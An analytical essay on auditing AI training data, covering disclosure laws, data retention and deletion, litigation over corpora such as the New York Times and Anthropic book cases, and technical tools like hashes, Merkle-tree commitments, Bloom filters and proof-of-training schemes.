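| Dates | First and last month of each developer's crawling | Period of collection and date of first use |
| Hashes of the content | Not required | Not required |

How much an auditor can learn under either law depends largely on how specific a developer chooses to be. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, before the California deadline, lists the sources of its training data as the public internet, partners, and users, human trainers and researchers. Those categories would fit almost any large developer and don't identify a specific source that an auditor could look up.

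xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the disclosures would expose its trade secrets and force it to speak. A federal judge refused a temporary block, and xAI asked an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to reverse that refusal at a hearing on November 18, 2026. The court had not published a decision by November 28.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that lists of sources will not produce accountability while developers' practices, standards and reasons stay hidden. Olmo 3 supports this argument, because its developers filtered the data so heavily that even a full list of the starting sources would be a poor guide to what the model learned.

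Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, writing in Techdirt in June 2026, calls this practically impossible. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and some owners register works without depositing a copy the public can view. The objection is strong for web pages, which rarely come with reliable copyright information. But a developer could list the addresses and dates of the pages it copied without knowing who owned them, and that list would be more useful to an auditor.

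### What developers must keep, and what they must delete

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the type and origin of the training data and how they selected and cleaned it. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to keep this documentation for ten years after a model's release. The documentation describes the training data but does not include it, so a developer could delete every page it had copied and still meet the requirement.

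The EU's 2019 copyright directive limits how long companies can keep the web pages they collect. It allows them to copy web content for data mining unless the owner has opted out, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. A company that wants to keep the corpus for audits after a model is finished has to argue that the mining still requires it. Research organizations have a clearer right, because the directive expressly lets them keep copies to verify their results.

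A copy kept to verify results is of limited use if nobody else may see it. Uncertainty about whether they could share the texts led RefinedGAW's developers to publish an index without them. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a Commission consultation on copyright, asks for an explicit right to share research datasets so that others can reproduce the work. The relationship between copyright and research was one of four subjects in the consultation, which was open until November 3, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

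Privacy law also favours deletion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization may keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a legitimate purpose, and people can ask it to erase their data. If a developer deletes a job seeker's résumé on request, the stored corpus no longer matches the one the model trained on, and a later audit may miss an item that caused harm. The regulation has exceptions, including one for data needed for a legal claim, so it does not force a developer to destroy evidence during a lawsuit.

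In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence begins once a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Before that, a developer is generally free to delete a corpus it no longer uses. Afterwards, the duty to preserve data can conflict with a duty to delete it. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in The New York Times's case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, and the obligation to keep saving new conversations ended that September. The order covered conversations rather than training data, but a long-term duty to keep web-scale training data would raise the same objection.

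Copyright owners may themselves want the evidence destroyed. In its complaint, The Times asked the court to order the destruction of all training sets that contain its articles, along with the models trained on them.

### Searching OpenAI's copy

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint cited a list OpenAI had published of the largest domains in WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2. The newspaper's domain was fifth, with 333,160 entries. The list was good evidence that OpenAI had copied Times articles in bulk, but it did not identify the articles or cover the private datasets behind later models.

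The newspaper's experts needed to search OpenAI's own copy of the training data. OpenAI gave experts for the Times and the publisher of the New York Daily News access to it on virtual machines that OpenAI ran. The publishers said that OpenAI engineers erased the experts' programs and search results on one machine on November 14, 2024, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since November 1.

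OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or the original file names. The publishers' lawyers told the court that without these, the recovered files could not be used to determine where the copied articles had gone into OpenAI's models, and that a week's work would have to be redone. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI, however, said the publishers had requested a change to the machine's settings and had stored their results on a drive meant only for temporary files. It denied that any evidence was lost.

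The publishers lost the record of their searches, but the training data survived and they could search it again. Press reports at the time sometimes implied that OpenAI had destroyed the training data itself. The incident is evidence of a practical weakness in this kind of inspection: the experts' notes sit on the computers of the company they are investigating. It also shows the importance of provenance, since the publishers got back the text of the files but could not use it to trace the articles.

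*Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has told the New York court that AI training is fair use, a kind of copying that needs no permission. The judge does not have to follow the department's opinion, but if the judge agreed with it, the publishers would gain little from proving that a given article was in OpenAI's corpus. They might still have claims about what the models write.

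### Two collections of books

OpenAI used two collections of books, known as Books1 and Books2, to train GPT-3. When authors sued, the company's lawyers disclosed that it had stopped using both for training in late 2021 and had deleted them in mid-2022 because they were no longer in use. The authors' lawyers believed the collections held more than 100,000 published books. In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion, which OpenAI had resisted. The messages may help show why OpenAI deleted the books, but they are much less useful than the files for determining whether a particular novel was included.

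Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries and kept them, including books it had decided not to train on. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that September.

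The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each work on a list of about 482,000. The two sides could draw up the list because the downloaded files and their catalogues still existed, and because books are unusually easy to identify. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The list is much shorter than the total of seven million copies because it excludes duplicates and books that did not meet these conditions. Authors can search the list for their own titles, which neither disclosure law enables them to do.

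The list identifies books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, because the surviving claims were about downloading and keeping copies. It does not show that any Claude model learned from a particular book. The method would also be hard to repeat for web pages, since the museum's page has no ISBN and probably no registration. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files after final judgment, unless another legal duty obliges it to keep them, so the evidence behind the list will then be much harder to consult than the list itself.

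### A publisher with no evidence of training

The publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice several questions, two of them about training. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on November 3, the court's adviser concludes that the two training questions are hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

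The adviser considers the questions about the chatbot's answers admissible because the articles had presumably been used in them. A chatbot can retrieve a news page while it is answering, and the user can see the result. Training gives the publisher no comparable evidence. The adviser still discusses the law on training, and the court does not have to follow him. But under his reasoning, a publisher that cannot show its work was in a training corpus may not get a ruling on whether the copying was legal.

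### The auditors due by December 31

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance (Stan, 2026).

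None of these commitments mentions training data. An auditor who wanted to know whether a model had learned from dangerous material might ask to see the corpus, but the published terms do not require the company to show it or keep it for a later audit. The commitments are voluntary, and no deadline has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

### Is secrecy the real barrier?

These cases support a serious objection to worrying about web decay, which is that secrecy hinders auditors far more. The developer usually has a copy of its training data, so if a court orders a search, experts can find the museum's paragraphs even if the museum's website is gone. If nobody can order a search, even a perfectly preserved web would not help much, because outsiders do not know which pages the developer took.

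For a recent commercial model whose developer describes its data in a few general categories, more disclosure would help an auditor far more than better web archives. Like Company's difficulty did not come from vanished articles. The New York Times could presumably produce its own articles, but it still needed access to OpenAI's machines.

But the objection assumes that the developer's copy will still exist and be complete when someone gets to inspect it. OpenAI's two book collections were no longer available in full. LAION never kept the pictures its list refers to. Other copies survive without reliable records of where each item came from. By allowing gaps in the summaries of older models, the EU officially acknowledges that some records may be beyond recovery.

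Even when a copy exists, an outsider has trouble checking that it is complete. In an inspection like the one in New York, the experts can search only what the developer has put on the machine. To test whether anything is missing, they need an independent record of what the developer collected, such as old public captures. If a developer says it used a certain Common Crawl release, and that release is still available, the experts can search the machine for pages from it. A few absences would prove little, since filters remove most pages, but if every page from one large publisher were missing, the developer would have to explain why.

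Decay also makes a late disclosure less useful. Suppose a developer that had deleted its corpus were forced to publish the full list of addresses. Judging by the RefinedGAW trial, outsiders could recover much of the corpus if the list were released within a year or so. If it were released after a decade of litigation, they would depend mainly on what the archives had saved.

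## Ways to keep training data checkable

Dataset makers could have avoided many of these losses by saving a little more when they collected the data. A hash of each item takes almost no storage, while a complete copy held by someone other than the developer takes much more and raises legal problems. These measures mainly help with future models, because a page that nobody saved can't be recovered.

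### Hashes of each item

A published hash lets anyone check a copy without revealing the original. For example, nobody can reconstruct the museum's photograph from its hash. But a hash can reveal content short enough to guess, such as a phone number, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all 5.85 billion LAION-5B images would take up about 190 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images themselves.

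Of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, came with cryptographic hashes of the images. Neither had an official download program. Of the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset, only one could check the hashes, and the PubFig program did so only if the user ran a separate script. One version of LAION-5B included hashes, but they covered the text of each image's web address and caption, not the image itself.

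After the researchers' warning, six datasets added hashes, all of them from Google or LAION. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they observed. But three large datasets released after the study first appeared still had no hashes.

A test on Google's CC3M dataset shows the limits of strict checking. In 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the hashes of the original files from 2018. A program that enforced the hashes would discard the other 1.8 million, many of which may only have been resized or compressed by a website. That is a large loss for someone who wants to train a model. An auditor would know which 1.1 million images were exact but could not restore the rest.

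Perceptual hashes would accept more of the resized pictures, but an attacker can design a different picture to pass the check. The hashes also have to come from the original files. A maintainer who didn't keep those can only hash whatever the addresses return now.

Users also have to trust the maintainer to give everyone the same list. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of each dataset's addresses, captions and hashes, similar to the logs that record websites' security certificates. Anyone could then see if a maintainer, or someone who had broken into the maintainer's systems, was giving different users different versions.

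### Datasets that store their content

If the maintainer stores the content, users no longer depend on the original websites. *Public Domain 12M* describes a collection of 12.4 million images that its creators could store because the sources had marked them as public domain or released them under CC0, a licence that waives copyright. They selected these from 38 million images they had downloaded, mostly from museums, libraries, archives and Wikimedia Commons. Storing the images also saves the museums from having to send the same files to every new user.

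Anyone can flag an image, which hides it at once. Reviewers then restore it or choose a replacement from about 25 million spare images, matching features such as content, size and visual appeal. Each item has a change log. Replacing images keeps the dataset stable for training, but an auditor of an older model needs the version its developer used. If an original image exposed someone's private information, a similar picture would not reveal that to the auditor.

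Stored content can still lack provenance. The first release contained the images and AI-written captions but not the other metadata the team had collected. Its website does let people review the full collection with the metadata.

The collection is about 0.2% of the size of LAION-5B. It also over-represents Western countries and older material, so training on it might give a model many examples of steam engines but few of smartphones.

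Text collections have similar gaps. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. German Commons, another openly licensed corpus from 2025, has 154 billion tokens, compared with about 382 billion in the German part of FineWeb2, which comes from Common Crawl. According to *RefinedGAW*, 36% of German Commons' tokens are in documents longer than 131,072 tokens, about the length of a book, because much of the corpus comes from books and legal sources. German Commons doesn't give the documents' web addresses.

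Openly licensed collections make it easy to audit models trained only on them, but they are little help in auditing models trained on the wider web, where most pages have no open licence.

### Records of each capture

For a corpus made from stored crawls, recording where each text came from may be enough. A full record would include the page's address, the crawl date, the archive file containing the capture, its position in that file, and the permissions in force that day, such as the site's robots.txt. With the file name and position, an auditor could fetch the museum's page from a Common Crawl release without searching billions of others.

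The records would take up little storage. At 300 bytes each, records for the 3.15 billion documents in Olmo 3's final web mix would need slightly under a terabyte.

RefinedGAW's index is a partial example. When its developers removed exact duplicates, they kept every copy's address and capture date, along with links to other versions of the text from the same address. These records matter because 32% of the web texts and 58% of the PDF texts appeared in more than one crawl. If a museum and a hobby site had published identical text, the index would list both addresses. The published index doesn't include positions in the archive files or the permissions at the time of capture, so an auditor would need the archive's help to find either.

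Publishing web addresses also has risks. An address can contain a person's name or reveal something sensitive about them, and an attacker can use a list of addresses to find expired domains to buy. RefinedGAW's developers accept requests to correct or remove entries.

A capture record is also reliable only if the developer who writes it is honest. An auditor can check the record against the capture if the capture is public, but would have to trust the developer if the crawl is private.

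### A searchable record of a hidden corpus

A developer that won't release its corpus could still let outsiders test whether a passage is in it. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes doing this with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which passages a corpus contains.

A Bloom filter starts as a long row of zeros. For each passage added, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the program changes those positions to ones. To look up a passage, the program checks its positions. If any is still zero, the passage was never added. If all are ones, it probably was, but other passages may have filled the same positions.

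The team behind StarCoder, a code-writing model, published a record like this for the model's training data. The record stores 50-character strings and takes up 26 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the data, according to *StarCoder* (2023).

How the filter divides the text affects what it can find. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) used a filter for The Stack v2, a later code corpus, to check whether models had seen the buggy or the corrected version of a program. This filter held consecutive, non-overlapping passages of 50 tokens, so a copied passage is certain to contain a whole one only if it is at least 99 tokens long. Many test questions are shorter than that, so a failed search would not show that they were absent from the corpus. A single changed word can also prevent a match.

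The developer builds the filter, and could leave out an embarrassing source. Outsiders would see only that their searches found nothing.

### One fingerprint for the whole corpus

A commitment makes it harder to change the story later. The developer publishes one short fingerprint of the whole corpus at training time, and can later prove that a given page was part of it. The usual method is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For a corpus of four pages, the developer computes:

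- a hash of each page: *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄;
- a hash of each pair: *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄);
- the root: *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

The developer publishes only the root. Suppose page 3 belongs to the museum, which still has the exact text. To prove that the page was in the corpus, the developer supplies *h*₄ and *h*₁₂, without showing the museum any other page. The museum hashes its own copy to get *h*₃, combines that with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and then combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄. If the result matches the published root, the page was in the corpus.

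The proof stays short as the corpus grows because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of pages it can hold. For Olmo 3's 3.15 billion documents, the proof would take 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

To prove that a page was absent, the developer has to sort the hashes before building the tree. Suppose the four hashes are 12, 35, 61 and 88, and the museum's page has the hash 47. The developer proves that 35 and 61 are in the second and third positions, which leaves no room for 47 between them. But if the list is out of order, 47 could be at the end, so someone has to check the order of the whole list, or the developer has to prove it cryptographically.

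*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a scheme in which a developer keeps a hashed list of removed records and proves that a record is gone by showing that it is on the list. This suits someone who has asked a company to delete their data, but it doesn't help with a page the company says it never had.

A proof of absence covers only one exact version of a text, which is a serious weakness for web pages. The developer could truthfully prove that the museum's page was absent while holding a copy with a different footer. Even an honest developer's proof could mislead, because the developer might have extracted the text differently. Hashing each sentence separately would catch more copies but would make the tree much larger.

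What the developer hashes also matters. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) builds the tree from document IDs, which fix the text only if each ID depends on the document's content. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each training example and ties the root to a list of the data's sources, the processing code and the rules for what the developer may include. That would let an auditor check the data's listed sources as well as its content.

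If the developer keeps only the root, it can't prove anything about a particular page. If it also keeps the pages' hashes, which would take about 100 gigabytes for Olmo 3's documents, it can delete the pages themselves and still confirm any page that someone else finds in an archive.

### Proving that the model came from the corpus

A developer could commit to a clean corpus and then train on a different one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check which data the developer trained on, called "proof of training data". The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take too much compute, so the verifier relies on checks that need less.

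One check uses the dataset to control how training begins. The developer hashes each item *d*, joins the hashes to a random number *r*, and hashes the result to get a seed:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*)

The symbol ∘ means "joined to". The seed determines the model's starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the training data. Changing one letter on one page gives a completely different order, so a developer can't easily substitute a cleaner dataset afterwards and make it fit the checkpoints.

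Another check relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier calculates

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

This score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the item or invented the checkpoint. The verifier can also retrain a suspicious stretch and compare the resulting weights with the developer's.

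Choi and colleagues tested the scheme mainly on a small version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The scheme exposed false records that joined two separate training runs or contained invented checkpoints. It could also detect when a developer had skipped 5% of the data in one stretch of training.

The scheme is much weaker against secret additions, because the verifier can't test for text they don't know about. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one stretch of training, the loss test didn't detect it. An unusually large change in the weights revealed the addition, and retraining confirmed it. A few extra pages would leave a much fainter trace, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

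The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), proving that a developer excluded particular licensed data is an unsolved problem.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to catch secret additions by recording every update to the model. Each entry contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the model before and after. The system repeats a random sample of updates, typically 1%, to check that the declared data produces the recorded result. If a developer hides data in *k* updates, the chance of catching at least one is about

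1 − 0.99^*k*

The chance of detection is over 99% for 500 updates but only 1% for one, so a developer who secretly added the museum's page once would probably not be caught. In tests, the system almost always caught additions large enough to poison a model.

If the record is accurate, people can use it to answer questions about small pieces of text. Outsiders could check that test questions were not in the declared data, even when a developer releases only the model's weights. But the fast version of the system depends on a disguised program that signs the records on the developer's computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program.

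Zero-knowledge proofs need less trust because they let a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its dataset and model and proves that it trained the model on that dataset. Auditors can then ask for calculations on the hidden data, each with its own proof. In principle, an auditor could ask how many pages contain a copyright notice.

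The obstacle to proving how a model was trained is computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system that proves each step of training, needs about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi's GPT-2 run would take half a year, and each step of a language model would take longer to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) considers fine-tuning the natural place to start, because developers can adapt a large model by training only a small added part.

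Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving the training. Instead, the developer locks the model's weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. The museum could therefore get a trustworthy loss for its page without seeing the model. But as with membership inference, a low loss wouldn't prove that the model trained on the page.

| Scheme | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Could it rule out one secret page? |
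|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the original training computation, plus any retraining | No |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time and 11% more memory | Not at a 1% checking rate |
| Kaizen | A small image network | 15 minutes per training step | In principle |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | About two minutes per proof, for the main calculations | No |

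Developers have to set up the first three before or during training. They can't add them later to a model whose training records are gone.

### Copies held by someone else

Hashes and proofs can show that a corpus existed, but an auditor who wants to read it needs a copy. A library, a regulator or a third party approved by a court could hold a sealed copy. This would protect against deletions like that of OpenAI's two book collections. It would also have let the New York Times's experts work on neutral computers instead of OpenAI's.

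Storing text is not the main difficulty. At about four bytes per token, the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches for its largest model would take up about 18 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Images need far more space, and secure rooms and staff would add to the cost.

The proposals differ in how much an outside party would hold. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests a public trust that would supply training data to developers, so an independent copy would exist from the start. To check that a developer had used nothing else, the trust would ask for checkpoints and repeat parts of the training. A developer could evade this check by training on private data first and presenting the result as an untrained model. Companies may also refuse to hand over their weights.

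*Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) describes a less demanding option, in which governments require developers to let qualified auditors run searches that trace a model's answers back to its training data. The auditors wouldn't need to read the whole corpus, but the developer would still control the only copy.

Trade secrets are an obstacle to all these plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors could repeat a small part of a training run and report only whether the result matched. It estimates that this is one to six years away, partly because today's chips are not secure enough. Until then, a site could limit what information leaves the building and employ staff who have little contact with outsiders. The proposal is for treaties between governments, and governments might accept more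 expense and inconvenience than a court would in a copyright case.

Some of the technology is already in use. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes work by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying data without the owner handing it over. In one case study, researchers brought their own dataset to an AI system inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. OpenMined had also begun a test programme to give researchers bulk access to Reddit's data. These projects show that outsiders can work with data they can't take away, but neither was a trial of a sealed training corpus.

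Copyright owners could object that a deposit is one more unauthorized copy. A custodian could respond by restricting access to reading rooms like the UK Web Archive's, or by admitting only named researchers and forbidding them to share the data. But such limits alone don't make a copy lawful, so a custodian would want a clear legal right before accepting a corpus full of copyrighted pages.

The security objection is strong, because a store of many companies' training data would attract thieves. The cyberattack on the British Library kept its web archive offline for about three years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of leaks and conflicts with data protection rules even when the developer stores the data itself. It suggests that data owners could keep their own records and submit them on request. For web pages, this would bring back the original problem, since a museum,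 for example, may have closed its site and deleted the files.

Privacy law may require a custodian to delete some items, such as a job seeker's résumé. With a hash tree, the custodian could erase the document and keep its hash, so the rest of the corpus would still match the published root. But the hash might itself count as personal data, and auditors could no longer read the document. For child abuse images, a custodian would probably have to leave the files out and rely on child protection groups to compare hashes.

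A custodian also needs to know that the deposit is complete. The custodian can compute the deposit's root and compare it with the one the developer published at training time. That would expose any page the developer had removed or altered since then, but not one left out from the beginning.
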